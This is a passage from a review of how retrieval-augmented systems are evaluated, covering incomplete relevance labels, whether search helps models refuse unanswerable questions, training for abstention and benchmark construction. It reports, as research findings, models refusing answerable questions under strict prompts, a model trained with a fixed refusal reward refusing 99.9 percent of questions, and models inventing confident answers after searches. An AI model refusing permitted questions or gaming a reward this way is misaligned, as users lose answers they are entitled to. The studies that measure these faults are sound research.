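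Missing marks can also lead a tester to credit the wrong part of a system. In the invented example about US senators, the right answer seemed to come from the model's memory, but an unmarked passage could have supplied it. After Ban and colleagues added the missing marks, search and answer either both succeeded or both failed on 84 percent of questions, up from 70 percent.

Some gaps in relevance judgments are clerical errors. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, contains copies of gold documents under other identifiers and counts those copies as irrelevant. Marking them as relevant raised nDCG@10 by only 0.001 to 0.004 on average, and the stronger retrievers gained the most.

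### Four retrievers on the same questions

In October 2026, Kochergin and Konovalov tested how reliable the no-gold label remains as the search improves. They used RECOR, a set of conversations, each built by expanding a question from a site such as StackExchange into three to five short turns. RECOR is also used in a contest at SemEval 2027. The contest doesn't score refusals with the no-gold label, but other researchers have used the label to train and test programs that detect missing evidence.

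The weakest of the four retrievers ran BM25 on the latest message alone, and the next weakest ran BM25 on the message plus the conversation so far. A third, called Fusion, combined three BM25 searches whose queries Claude Sonnet 5 had expanded. The strongest was a hybrid that added dense retrieval to Fusion. Every retriever returned five documents for each of 858 turns.

Two LLM judges, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, read every set of five documents along with the conversation and the reference answer. They rated the documents as supporting the core of the answer fully, partly or not at all. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited 250 of the sets with no information about which retriever they came from or whether they contained a gold document.

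In the table, precision is the share of sets that really lacked the answer, among those without a gold document. It leaves out sets that held part of the answer.

| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Sets with no gold document | Sets lacking the answer (phi-4) | Precision of "no gold" (phi-4) | Precision of "no gold" (audit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest message | 0.18 | 72% | 45% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
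| BM25, whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 18% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Fusion | 0.55 | 23% | 8% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 0.59 | 18% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The no-gold label was right about two times in three with the weakest retriever. With the strongest, it was right one time in ten according to phi-4 and one time in five according to the audit. The audit's figures are rough because it covered only 50 sets without a gold document per retriever, but they fall just as clearly. The label's precision also fell in each of RECOR's 11 subject areas.

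### Counting the hybrid retriever's failures

The hybrid retriever returned no gold document for about 158 of the 858 turns, which count as failed searches under the no-gold label. But phi-4 labeled only 42 of the 858 sets of passages as lacking the answer.

Most of those 42 sets are not among the 158. phi-4 found the full answer in 72 percent of the 158, or about 114. A precision of 0.10 then implies that about 13 lacked the answer, and the remaining 31 or so held part of it. The other 29 sets that lacked the answer must have contained a gold document. Some turns have several gold documents, and finding one may not be enough. phi-4 may also have labeled too many sets as lacking the answer, since it gave that label to 59 of the 858 sets made up entirely of gold documents. By phi-4's labels, a tester who relied on gold documents would have reported over a hundred failures that didn't happen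 and missed about two thirds of those that did.

Part of the fall in precision comes from a change in the base rate, the share of sets that lack the answer. Suppose a label catches 90 percent of the sets that lack the answer and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that have it. If 500 of 1,000 sets lack the answer, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 0.90. If a better retriever leaves only 50 sets without the answer, the label flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, and its precision drops to 0.32 even though its error rates haven't changed.

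Kochergin and Konovalov therefore also calculated Youden's J, which does not depend on the base rate. It is the share of insufficient sets that a label flags minus the share of sufficient sets that it flags, so it is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a useless one. J stays at 0.80 in the invented example. It fell from 0.52 with the weakest retriever to 0.15 with the strongest for the no-gold label, so that label did become less informative.

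The results also depend on how testers treat partial answers. If sets with part of the answer count as insufficient, the no-gold label overcounts insufficient sets by only 7 to 30 percent under phi-4. But the label is still applied to the wrong sets, and precision falls from 0.72 to 0.28.

### Are the judges too lenient?

An LLM judge might accept any document on the right topic. A stronger retriever finds more of these documents, so lenient judges could produce the same pattern even if the relevance judgments were complete. This worry is reasonable because when Ban and colleagues had a single Llama 3.3 70B judge label passages, it correctly labelled 97.5 percent of the relevant ones but only 50.2 percent of the irrelevant ones.

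Kochergin and Konovalov's simplest check, which needs no judge, was to search the sets without a gold document for near-verbatim copies of one. Such copies appeared in 1.6 percent of these sets for the weakest retriever, 16.4 percent for Fusion and 9.5 percent for the hybrid. Some of the labels are therefore wrong, more often with the better retrievers, but the copies account for only a small part of the effect.

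They also gave the judges sets of documents retrieved for a different conversation on the same subject, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets, and phi-4 accepted 35, or 4 percent. Four smaller models accepted between 7 and 31 percent, which is too many for measuring how often the label fails. With each of these models as the judge, precision also fell as the search improved.

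This check can't rule out leniency towards documents about the question asked. To test for that, they had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the documents returned by every retriever except the hybrid. When phi-4 had found the answer in a set without a gold document, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 62 to 67 percent of the time. When phi-4 had found no answer, Qwen3-4B was right 23 to 30 percent of the time. The gap suggests that phi-4 was detecting real evidence, although the correct answers in the second group mean that either phi-4 missed some evidence or Qwen3-4B filled gaps from memory.

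The exact numbers remain uncertain, and the direction of the change is much better supported than the figure of 0.10. The audit and phi-4 gave the same three-way label to only 64 percent of the audited sets. All the judges saw the reference answer, and no human checked the RECOR labels.

The no-gold label may also be unusually unreliable on RECOR. The dataset includes documents that were added to make the search harder. They resemble the right ones but supposedly don't answer the question, like the one about glucose oxidase. For Fusion, 41 percent of the answers that phi-4 found in sets without a gold document came from these supposed distractors. Another 19 percent came from a gold document for a different turn of the conversation, and 13 percent from a neighbouring section of a gold page.

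### How a correct answer loses points

A perfect model would answer whenever the documents contain the answer and refuse whenever they don't, so its correct refusal rate should be 100 percent. Under the no-gold label, its measured rate would instead equal the label's precision, because the model would refuse only the flagged sets that really lack the answer. By phi-4's labels, that rate would be 68 percent with the weakest retriever and 10 percent with the strongest, leaving out partial answers. A developer who upgraded the retriever would see the measured rate fall sharply even though the model still refused correctly.

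A score over all the questions would be less distorted. With the weakest retriever, phi-4 found 173 sets that had the full answer but no gold document, or 20 percent of the 858 turns. With the hybrid, it found about 114, or 13 percent. If a benchmark counted every answer to these as wrong, it would understate a perfect model's score by up to 20 points with the weakest retriever and up to 13 with the hybrid. The error in the overall score therefore shrinks as retrieval improves, even though the refusal rate becomes meaningless.

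Kochergin and Konovalov tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were far from perfect, but their results also depended on the choice of label. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model is more confident about a randomly chosen answerable set than about a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With the hybrid retriever, the three models scored 0.50 to 0.54 under the no-gold label. Under phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B scored 0.72 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.68.

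Scoring against the no-gold label also ranked the wrong kind of detector first. With BM25 on the whole conversation, the search engine's top score predicted this label better than any of the models (0.73 against 0.63 for the best model), although it involves no reading of the documents. This makes sense, because the label records whether the search found particular documents. With phi-4's labels instead, Qwen3-4B was the best detector, at 0.74.

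Replacing the no-gold label with phi-4's judgment changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of the 258 comparisons that a study of refusals might report, and 13 of those 75 reversed direction. Using Qwen3-14B as the judge instead of phi-4 changed 25 comparisons and reversed none, so the choice of judge mattered less than whether a model read the documents.

### Older datasets with the same fault

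Similar errors occur when annotators, not a program, decide that a question has no answer. Asai and Choi examined 350 questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu from *TyDi QA*, which pairs each question with one Wikipedia article. Annotators had agreed that none of the 350 had an answer in its article. In each language, 50 to 74 percent were simple factual questions paired with an article that didn't answer them. One Japanese question was how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. The dataset paired it with an article about a voice actor, but Japanese Wikipedia's article on Lombardi gives his age as 57.

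About half of the answers to these factual questions were on another Wikipedia page, and roughly a quarter were in a table or summary box that the dataset's makers had removed from the same page. A system that searched all of Wikipedia could find many of these answers but would be marked wrong under the original labels.

Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues ran into this problem in *CLAPNQ* (2025) when they added a search to questions from Natural Questions. A model they had trained for the task refused 89.5 percent of the unanswerable questions when it received one passage from the original page, but only 40.1 percent when it received the top three from a search of 178,891 passages. Some of the additional responses may have been correct, because human annotators found relevant passages in the search results for five out of ten "unanswerable" questions. If half of all the questions had become answerable,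 a perfect model would refuse only about 50 percent of them. Ten questions are too few to establish that share, and a relevant passage doesn't always contain the answer, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to model error.

MTRAG's annotators corrected the search results at every turn, so the dataset gives some idea of how the no-gold label performs when passages are marked more carefully. Kochergin and Konovalov ran five retrievers on its 777 turns with marked passages and had phi-4 label the results. The no-gold label's precision fell from 0.72 with the weakest retriever to 0.50 with the strongest. This decline was much smaller than on RECOR, but the retrievers also covered a narrower range, with nDCG@10 from 0.18 to 0.42. With the strongest retriever, phi-4 found the answer in 109 sets that had no gold document. In 56 of these, the evidence came only from passages that the annotators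 had never seen for that turn.

MTRAG's human annotations also provide some evidence on how lenient phi-4 is. It accepted only 8 percent of the passages that annotators had looked at and rejected, compared with 59 percent of those they had marked as relevant.

MTRAG's "unanswerable" label means that the annotators found no relevant passage. Katsis and colleagues acknowledge that using the Elser retriever to build the data may favour Elser. MTRAG's scoring rule gives 1 point for "I don't know" on an unanswerable question and 0 for any answer. This is fair when the model receives no passages. In that setting, Rosenthal and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models refused far more reliably than the models tested a year earlier. The rule is less fair when systems search for passages themselves. Kochergin and Konovalov report that 27 systems in the 2026 SemEval contest retrieved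 relevant passages for one question labelled unanswerable. Under the MTRAG rule, a system that used those passages to answer correctly would score zero.

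## Does searching help a system admit that it has no answer?

When no document answers a question, a search still returns passages to the language model. If those passages cover everything except the point in question, they might lead the model to respond that it has no answer, or they might give it material for a plausible wrong one. Three studies from 2026 tested the same models on unanswerable questions with and without search, and their results seem to conflict.

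Thakur and colleagues found in October that searching once helps models a great deal in recognizing questions they can't answer. Their test has 300 questions about features added to *Minecraft* after the date of the corpus. They ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking (reasoning written out before the answer), for a total of 40 configurations. Searching once raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of the 40. Letting the model search again, up to twice, lowered the rate in 30.

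Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) reported in January, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, that search makes refusals rarer. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, on 594 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.3 points, from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, and lowered correct refusals of the unanswerable ones by 7.0 points, from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. The paper gives these as relative changes of 24.0 and 12.8 percent.

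*HopRefusalBench*, from August, has 889 unanswerable questions, each joining a flawed question to one to four ordinary facts. The best of ten models, Qwen3.5-397B, refused for the right reason on 42.9 percent of the questions with search. The other nine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse with search than without it.

| Test (average over models) | No search | One search | Repeated searches allowed |
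|---|---|---|---|
| *Minecraft*, strict grading | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| *Minecraft*, lenient grading | 49.5% | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Xie and colleagues | 54.7% | not tested | 47.7% |
| *HopRefusalBench* | 33.1% | not tested | 23.0% |

Lenient grading also accepts premise denials, such as the claim that copper horse armor doesn't exist.

General caution does not explain the *Minecraft* gain, because with one search the models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3 percent, up from 90.6), and their accuracy on these rose from 24.3 to 68.5 percent. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. With one search and no thinking, Gemma 4 31B correctly refused 83.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-Next 80B refused only 13.0 percent.

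### One small model and many unfinished runs

Much of the drop in the two less favourable studies has a narrow cause. In the study by Xie and colleagues, Hermes 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 60.8 percent without search to 27.5 percent with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7 to 50.2 percent, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The printed average without search, 54.7 percent, seems to be an error, because the nine rates in the table average 53.6.

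However, searching was optional for these models, and they often didn't do it. On questions that six of them handled correctly, they averaged 0.62 searches per question. The effect of an actual search could therefore be larger than 2.5 points.

In *HopRefusalBench*, a rule about search limits accounts for most of the fall in correct refusals. Each model could make up to eight searches per question. If it used all eight without writing a response, the run ended without a request for a final answer and counted as a failure. Seven of the ten models did this on 23 to 55 percent of the questions, and their rates of correct refusal fell by 10 to 18 points. The rates for the other three, which nearly always finished, changed by between −3.3 and +1.5 points.

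| Model | Correct refusals, no search | Correct refusals, with search | Runs with no response | Correct refusals among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 4.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 23.3% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 33.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 47.0% | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 50.4% | 28% |

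The last column divides correct refusals by the number of runs that produced a response. On this measure, all ten models are within six points of their rates without search, five above and five below. The comparison somewhat favours search, because questions with long chains of facts caused more unfinished runs and were also harder to refuse correctly, which left easier questions among the finished runs. Even so, it provides little evidence that search made these models much worse at recognising a flawed question.

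The same rule affects the paper's most striking claim, that with search a model loses 20 to 67 percent of its correct refusals and fixes only 4 to 17 percent of its failures. Those percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. Without search, the ten models together made about 2,940 correct refusals. With search, they lost about 1,360 of these and gained about 460 new ones. The three models that nearly always finished lost about 250 and gained about 205. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance, since each model answered each question only once per setting.

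An unfinished run is still bad for the user, who waits through eight searches and gets no answer. But it often replaced a false answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 64.2 percent of the questions as if they were sound without search, and 35.1 percent with it.

### A flaw in the question or a gap in the corpus

The studies also used different kinds of unanswerable question. Xie and colleagues asked who won the 2030 World Cup, for example, and anyone can tell from the wording that nobody knows the answer. To tell whether a wiki covers copper horse armor, a model needs to see what the wiki contains, and a search gives it some of that information. This would explain why the models refused only 17 percent of the *Minecraft* questions before searching (under strict grading) but about half of the others.

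Within the study by Xie and colleagues, the effect of search varied with the defect. The next table leaves out Hermes 3.

| Why the question has no answer | Example | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | who won the 2030 World Cup | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | how many eggs tigers lay | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing detail | the capital of Georgia | 27.1% | 23.2% |

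When a question leaves out a detail, a search can suggest an interpretation. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama 3.2 3B first replied that the question needed to specify which shooting. After one search, it named Damageplan, the band on stage during a shooting at an Ohio nightclub in 2004.

Questions with missing details were also the hardest in *HopRefusalBench*. With search, the models correctly refused 1.2 to 11.6 percent of them, compared with 11.0 to 27.4 percent of questions whose answer nobody knows and 17.1 to 59.0 percent of questions with a false premise.

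The position of the flaw also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B refused 55.4 percent of the questions whose flaw came in the last step, but only about 30 percent of those where further steps followed it. Those later steps give a model something to look up, which it can do only by accepting the flawed premise. One such question asks for the most valuable sports team in the league of the team that Bo Jackson currently plays for, although Jackson retired in the 1990s. Kimi K2.5 pointed this out when it had no search, but after seven searches it treated his role as an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox as membership of the team and named the most valuable club in baseball.

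### What the search returns

Retrieved text might also help directly, by contradicting the premise or stating that the answer is unknown. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check whether the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave such a warning. The models refused 89 to 99 percent of the time when every document gave one, and 16 to 20 percent when none did. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents contained a warning, probably because people write much less about what is unknown than about what they know.

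This comparison can't show that the warnings caused the refusals. Documents about a famous myth are likely to call it a myth, and a model may well have learned that in training. To test the effect directly, Xie and colleagues added ten invented documents per question to the corpus, each explaining why information on the topic was unavailable. Refusals rose only from 50.2 to 53.8 percent, perhaps because the search seldom ranked these documents highly.

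Retrieved text that supports an answer can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have correctly rejected. Without a search, Kimi K2 replied that nobody had ever established a location for Atlantis. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts favour as the site. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o mini first explained that dragons are mythical. After a search turned up Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are lizards, it replied that these eat small rodents.

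The *Minecraft* results show that a model doesn't need an explicit warning to detect that an item is missing from the corpus. The corpus contains no notice that later items are missing, but passages about similar items were enough in most cases.

Passages that resemble the answer too closely seem to reduce this benefit. Thakur and colleagues compared search methods on 12 models, each reading five passages. BM25 alone gave the most correct refusals, 59.4 percent on average, but the lowest accuracy on answerable questions, about 66 percent. Hybrid retrieval gave 54.7 percent correct refusals and 70.1 percent accuracy. Adding query rewriting and re-ranking changed these to 49.8 and 71.4 percent. The differences for individual models were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, but all 12 gave fewer correct refusals with these two additions than with hybrid retrieval alone. A developer who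 improves the search may therefore need to recheck refusals, and not only because of the labelling errors that come with a better retriever.

Irrelevant detail in the question has a similar effect. Each *Minecraft* question opens with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, before it asks about the armor. For 71 percent of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that matched the scene but didn't help answer the question. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, correct refusals rose from 50.9 to 57.4 percent, and all ten models they tested improved. People often explain their situation before they ask something, so a test that leaves out such context would overstate how well a system refuses in use.

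### Why further searches can hurt

In the repeated-search version of the *Minecraft* test, the model starts with the same five passages. It is then prompted to judge whether these are enough to answer the question and, if they aren't, to write one to five follow-up questions to search for. This can happen twice, and each round adds at most five passages. The prompt has no option for saying that no search will help.

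One question asks for the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after March 2025. Without a search, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. With one search, it found nothing relevant and declined to answer. With further searches, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, claimed the two were the same, and described the Magma Cube's three sizes.

Part of the drop in correct refusals comes from reading more text. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also ran a single search that returned ten passages. Correct refusals averaged 56.8 percent with five passages, 51.7 percent with ten and 44.9 percent with repeated searches. But retrieving less also lowers accuracy on answerable questions. In a separate comparison, eight models averaged 58.5 percent correct refusals and 54.7 percent accuracy on answerable questions with one passage, and 49.9 and 72.2 percent with ten. Going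 from one passage to several is clearly worthwhile for most uses. Repeated searching is harder to justify on this corpus, because it raised accuracy by less than one point over a single search, from 68.5 to 69.3 percent, and lowered correct refusals by ten points.

That balance could differ for questions that need facts from several documents, where one search often isn't enough. Xie and colleagues varied how many searches o4-mini could make and found a modest early gain. The average of its accuracy and its refusal rate rose from 57.4 percent with no search to 59.9 with one and 60.9 with three, then stayed level or fell slightly up to a limit of 19. Over the same range, its rate of correct refusals fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent, and the number of tokens used per correct response rose more than twelvefold.

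Models also keep searching after they have found what they need. *HopRefusalBench* records when a model first had enough evidence to refuse for the right reason. Depending on the model, 12 to 58 percent of the runs that reached this point continued to search. In one of them, GPT-5.4 had to give the release date of the first number-one hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. After its first search, it had enough evidence to identify the mistake in the question, but it continued for another 15,000 tokens and connected Isaac Newton to Olivia Newton-John, whose song "Magic" came out in 1980.

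Earlier turns in a conversation can make a system less likely to refuse an unanswerable question. When Xie and colleagues placed answerable questions before an unanswerable one, GPT-4o mini refused the last question less often as the conversation grew longer. After a series of unanswerable questions, its refusal rate held steady or rose slightly. Tests usually present each question alone, but a user may get several good answers from an assistant before asking something it can't answer.

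### Grading rules and instructions

Differences in grading can't explain why the studies disagree. Xie and colleagues accepted any response that corrected a false premise, even if the model then answered the corrected question, which is closer to the lenient version of the *Minecraft* grading. Under that version, one search still raised refusals by 20.7 points, with a reliable increase in 32 of the 40 configurations. Repeated searching still lowered refusals in 22.

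The grading rule does change the size of the effect. Under strict grading, the gain from one search was 39.3 points. Almost half of that gain came from models admitting that they lacked information about an item instead of denying that it existed. These premise denials fell from 32.4 to 13.8 percent of responses.

The grading rule can also change how models rank. With one search, Command A admitted missing knowledge on 69.7 percent of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1 percent. If denying a question's premise also counts as a refusal, the rates are 72.0 and 73.9 percent. Newer models refused more often than older ones only under this lenient rule, because they denied more premises.

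Strict grading also penalises some sensible guesses. Thakur and colleagues kept questions such as whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools accept, and a player might well prefer "probably, because iron ones do" to a refusal. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data end in June 2024, scored 19.8 percent for accuracy on the unanswerable questions without searching, presumably by reasoning this way.

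*HopRefusalBench* counts a refusal only if it gives the right reason. This requirement lowered the models' scores only slightly, because between 85 and 98 percent of each model's refusals met it. In the test by Muhamed and colleagues, however, GPT-4o lost much of its score by naming the wrong flaw.

A more serious difference is in what the models were told about refusing. Thakur and colleagues told every model, with or without search, that it must refuse if it lacked the answer, and gave it a sentence to use. In HopRefusalBench, the models received only the question, with no mention that they could refuse, and had thinking switched off. Its low scores describe what models do by default, which is reasonable to measure, but a company would normally give its assistant instructions. Xie and colleagues also seem not to have mentioned refusal in their main experiment, since they tested an instruction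 about refusing separately.

| Six models, with search | Correct refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of refusal | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Told that the question may be unanswerable | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Told this and shown examples | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Asked first whether the question is answerable | 61.5% | 69.9% |

Without search or instructions, the same six models averaged 52.5 percent. A short instruction therefore improved their average about four times as much as search had worsened it, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues also found a large effect of prompts in their tests.

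An overly strict instruction can also make models decline answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt from RefusalBench that allows answers only from the supplied text, and gave the models one passage per question. The models declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones. Under the usual prompt, which lets them use their own knowledge, they declined 5 to 19 percent of the answerable ones. Some of the extra refusals were justified, because the models received the passage the question came from in only 46 percent of cases.

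The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. After allowing for one weak model and the unfinished runs, search did modest harm on flawed questions and brought a large gain on questions about missing documents. The type of question could plausibly explain the difference, but the models in the *Minecraft* test also had clear instructions to refuse, and nobody has yet varied the two separately. The wording of those prompts may have contributed too. The suggested refusal with search was that the context lacked the answer, whereas without search the model had to say that it did not know, which it may have been less likely to do.

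### Does more reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which combines 20 datasets, found that models refused less often after further training in reasoning. This is the main evidence against the idea that reasoning before answering might give a model time to notice that something is wrong with a question, but it comes from tests without retrieval.

Thakur and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same 13 models. Without search, thinking lowered correct refusals by an average of 14 points, with a reliable fall in eight models and a reliable rise in none. But slightly more than half of the lost refusals became premise denials, in which the model reasoned that the item couldn't exist. If denials count as refusals, the average instead rises by 1.9 points. These results show little sign that thinking produces more invented answers, but it did make the models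 worse at recognising that their knowledge may be out of date.

This explanation fits the *AbstentionBench* result less well, because Xie and colleagues adapted their own lenient grading prompt from that benchmark.

With one search, the average effect of thinking on the *Minecraft* questions almost disappeared, at −0.9 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points, and the other seven, which include the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, lost an average of 11.6. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by an average of 3.4 points. A developer would have to test the chosen model with thinking on and off to find out which is better for refusals.

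Reasoning had a very small effect in the figures reported by Xie and colleagues, although they conclude that it makes the problem worse. When o4-mini could search, its correct refusals fell from 46.6 percent at low effort to 46.2 at medium and 45.4 at high, a difference of about seven questions out of 594. The same model scored 49.2 percent at its default effort in the paper's main experiment, so some other detail of the setup mattered more than effort did. The thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-235B were also close, at 51.2 and 52.5 percent respectively with search. High effort used almost three times as many tokens per correct response as low effort.

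### Training a model to refuse

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it to refuse, but it is hard to make it refuse only the questions it can't answer from the documents. Trust-Align, which trains models to answer only from retrieved documents, raised correct refusals on the *Minecraft* questions from 57.0 to 89.7 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model then attempted only 42.7 percent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.9 to 24.5 percent.

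The refusals were poorly targeted. The smaller 3-billion-parameter version declined 395 answerable questions that were only slightly harder for it than the rest. Before the training, the same model had scored 43.2 percent on those questions and 49.1 percent on all the answerable ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because the *Minecraft* test allows answers from memory and the training forbids them.

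*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses rewards that also discourage needless refusals. On an answerable question, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for saying "I don't know". On an unanswerable one, it earns 0.3 for refusing and 0.7 more if it correctly explains what is missing. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model was trained this way without retrieved passages. When Thakur and colleagues tested it with search, it correctly refused 87.7 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the model it was built on.

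Most of that gain came from the prompt. Given the same prompt as Abstain-R1, the original model refused 75.7 percent, so training added the other 12 points. Training lowered attempts at answerable questions only slightly, from 75.9 to 73.1 percent. A developer who can't train a model could still get much of the benefit by copying the prompt, although the model would then decline about a quarter of the questions it should answer.

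The size of the reward for refusing is critical when training systems that search in several steps. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. When trained from scratch with 1 point for a correct answer and a fixed 0.05 for a refusal, the model ended up refusing 99.9 percent of the questions. An untrained system rarely finds the right answer, so the small but certain reward for refusing soon becomes the better choice, and the system stops searching before it has learned how.

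Their solution ties the reward to how hard each question is for the model. They first estimate the probability *p* that the model answers correctly without any training in refusal, then set the basic reward for refusing at

1 − *p*^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.13 on a question that the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5 percent of the time. Attempting an answer earns *p* on average, so refusing pays only when *p* is below about 0.25. A further adjustment changes the reward during training if the model refuses more or less often than expected.

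Applied to a model that had already learned to search, this method raised precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, from 55.9 to 66.2 percent. Wrong answers fell from roughly 44 to 28 per 100 questions, but overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, also fell, from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar precision, 64.9 percent, but reduced overall accuracy to 48.8 percent.

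All three test sets contain only answerable questions, so these results show that the model learned to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data instead of rewarding refusals. This had almost no effect on the model that could already search. Even when 30 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused fewer than 2 percent of the test questions.

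## How can a benchmark be built to predict performance in use?

Clean benchmarks can have unrealistic questions and incomplete labels, include questions that models can answer without retrieval, and leave out unanswerable questions. Researchers have proposed a fix for each fault, but no single test fixes them all, and most of the fixes take a lot of human work.

### Collecting a few real questions

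The proposal that needs the fewest resources is the checklist in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, which treats synthetic and authentic questions as complementary tests. The developer first generates a synthetic set to check that the search works across the whole corpus, then collects 50 to 100 questions from intended users. The developer then compares the two sets by topic, length, source documents and the share of questions that no single page can answer. The last steps are to choose a retriever that suits the real questions, taking waiting time into account, and to set rules for refusing questions or passing them to a person.

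Comparing the lengths and topics of synthetic and real questions requires no relevance judgments. In Warsaw, this would have shown that 7.5 percent of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, a topic missing from the synthetic set. Generating more synthetic questions would not have closed the gap, because a random sample of 165 already covered 93 percent of the topics in the full set of 1,851. The rest mostly covered additional documents rather than new topics.

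The checklist is better at revealing a mismatch than at measuring its effect, because 50 to 100 questions give only a rough score. It also includes a step for writing refusal rules but no test of whether the system follows them. The real questions with no matching page could serve as that test, once someone has confirmed that the corpus doesn't answer them.

### Setting the mix in advance

A developer who knows the mix of questions users ask but has too few examples can have a language model write more in the same proportions. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. The developer lists types of question and types of user, describes each type in plain words, and can give each a probability. For an embassy's chatbot, the users might be diplomats, students, workers and tourists. For each question,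 DataMorgana draws one type from every list, picks a random document and has a language model write three candidate questions with answers. It discards candidates that don't fit the description or whose answers the document doesn't support, then keeps one of the rest.

Filice and colleagues judged DataMorgana by how varied its questions are. They compared the grammatical patterns of the first five words in questions about coronavirus research. The three most common patterns accounted for 5.8 percent of DataMorgana's questions, 15.9 percent of those the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote without the lists, and 16.7 percent of those human experts wrote.

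More varied questions aren't necessarily more realistic. For Wikipedia, the real questions, which came from Google's logs, varied less in wording than DataMorgana's but more in meaning. The average similarity between the vectors of two questions was 0.016 for the real ones and 0.052 for DataMorgana's.

The tool starts each question from a random document, so it also spreads questions across the corpus, as the Warsaw generator did. It doesn't supply unanswerable questions either. Filice and colleagues left them out when they reproduced a rival generator, because it is too hard to guarantee that no document in a large corpus has the answer.

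DataMorgana's largest public trial was the LiveRAG challenge of May 2025. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report that 70 teams applied and 25 competed, each with two hours to answer 500 new questions from a corpus of 15 million web documents. The time limit made it hard to tune a system to the test, and every team had to use the same model, Falcon3-10B, to write its answers. The questions included keyword searches and mild and severe misspellings, but the organisers guaranteed that the corpus contained answers to all of them.

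Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and also graded the answers, which could favour answers in its own style. In a check on 105 questions, however, human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.88 across the 13 leading teams, and both methods put the same four teams at the top, though in a different order.

Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) later released 895 of the questions, with difficulty ratings, in *LiveRAG*. Keyword searches and badly misspelt questions tended to be harder, but most differences between question types were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the rating scale is hard, so anyone using the ratings should check them against the accompanying average scores. Carmel and colleagues also urge caution in drawing conclusions about real use, because the questions are projections of what users might need.

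### Paying people to judge many passages

*UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) points out that DataMorgana marks at most two passages per question as relevant, so other relevant passages go unmarked. TREC's RAG track fixes this by having people grade the passages that many different systems return. In the track's second year, all participants received the same 105 questions, and assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the question they covered (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

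The assessors did not have time to cover everything, so they chose 22 of the 105 questions and covered only the three submissions that each group had given the highest priority.

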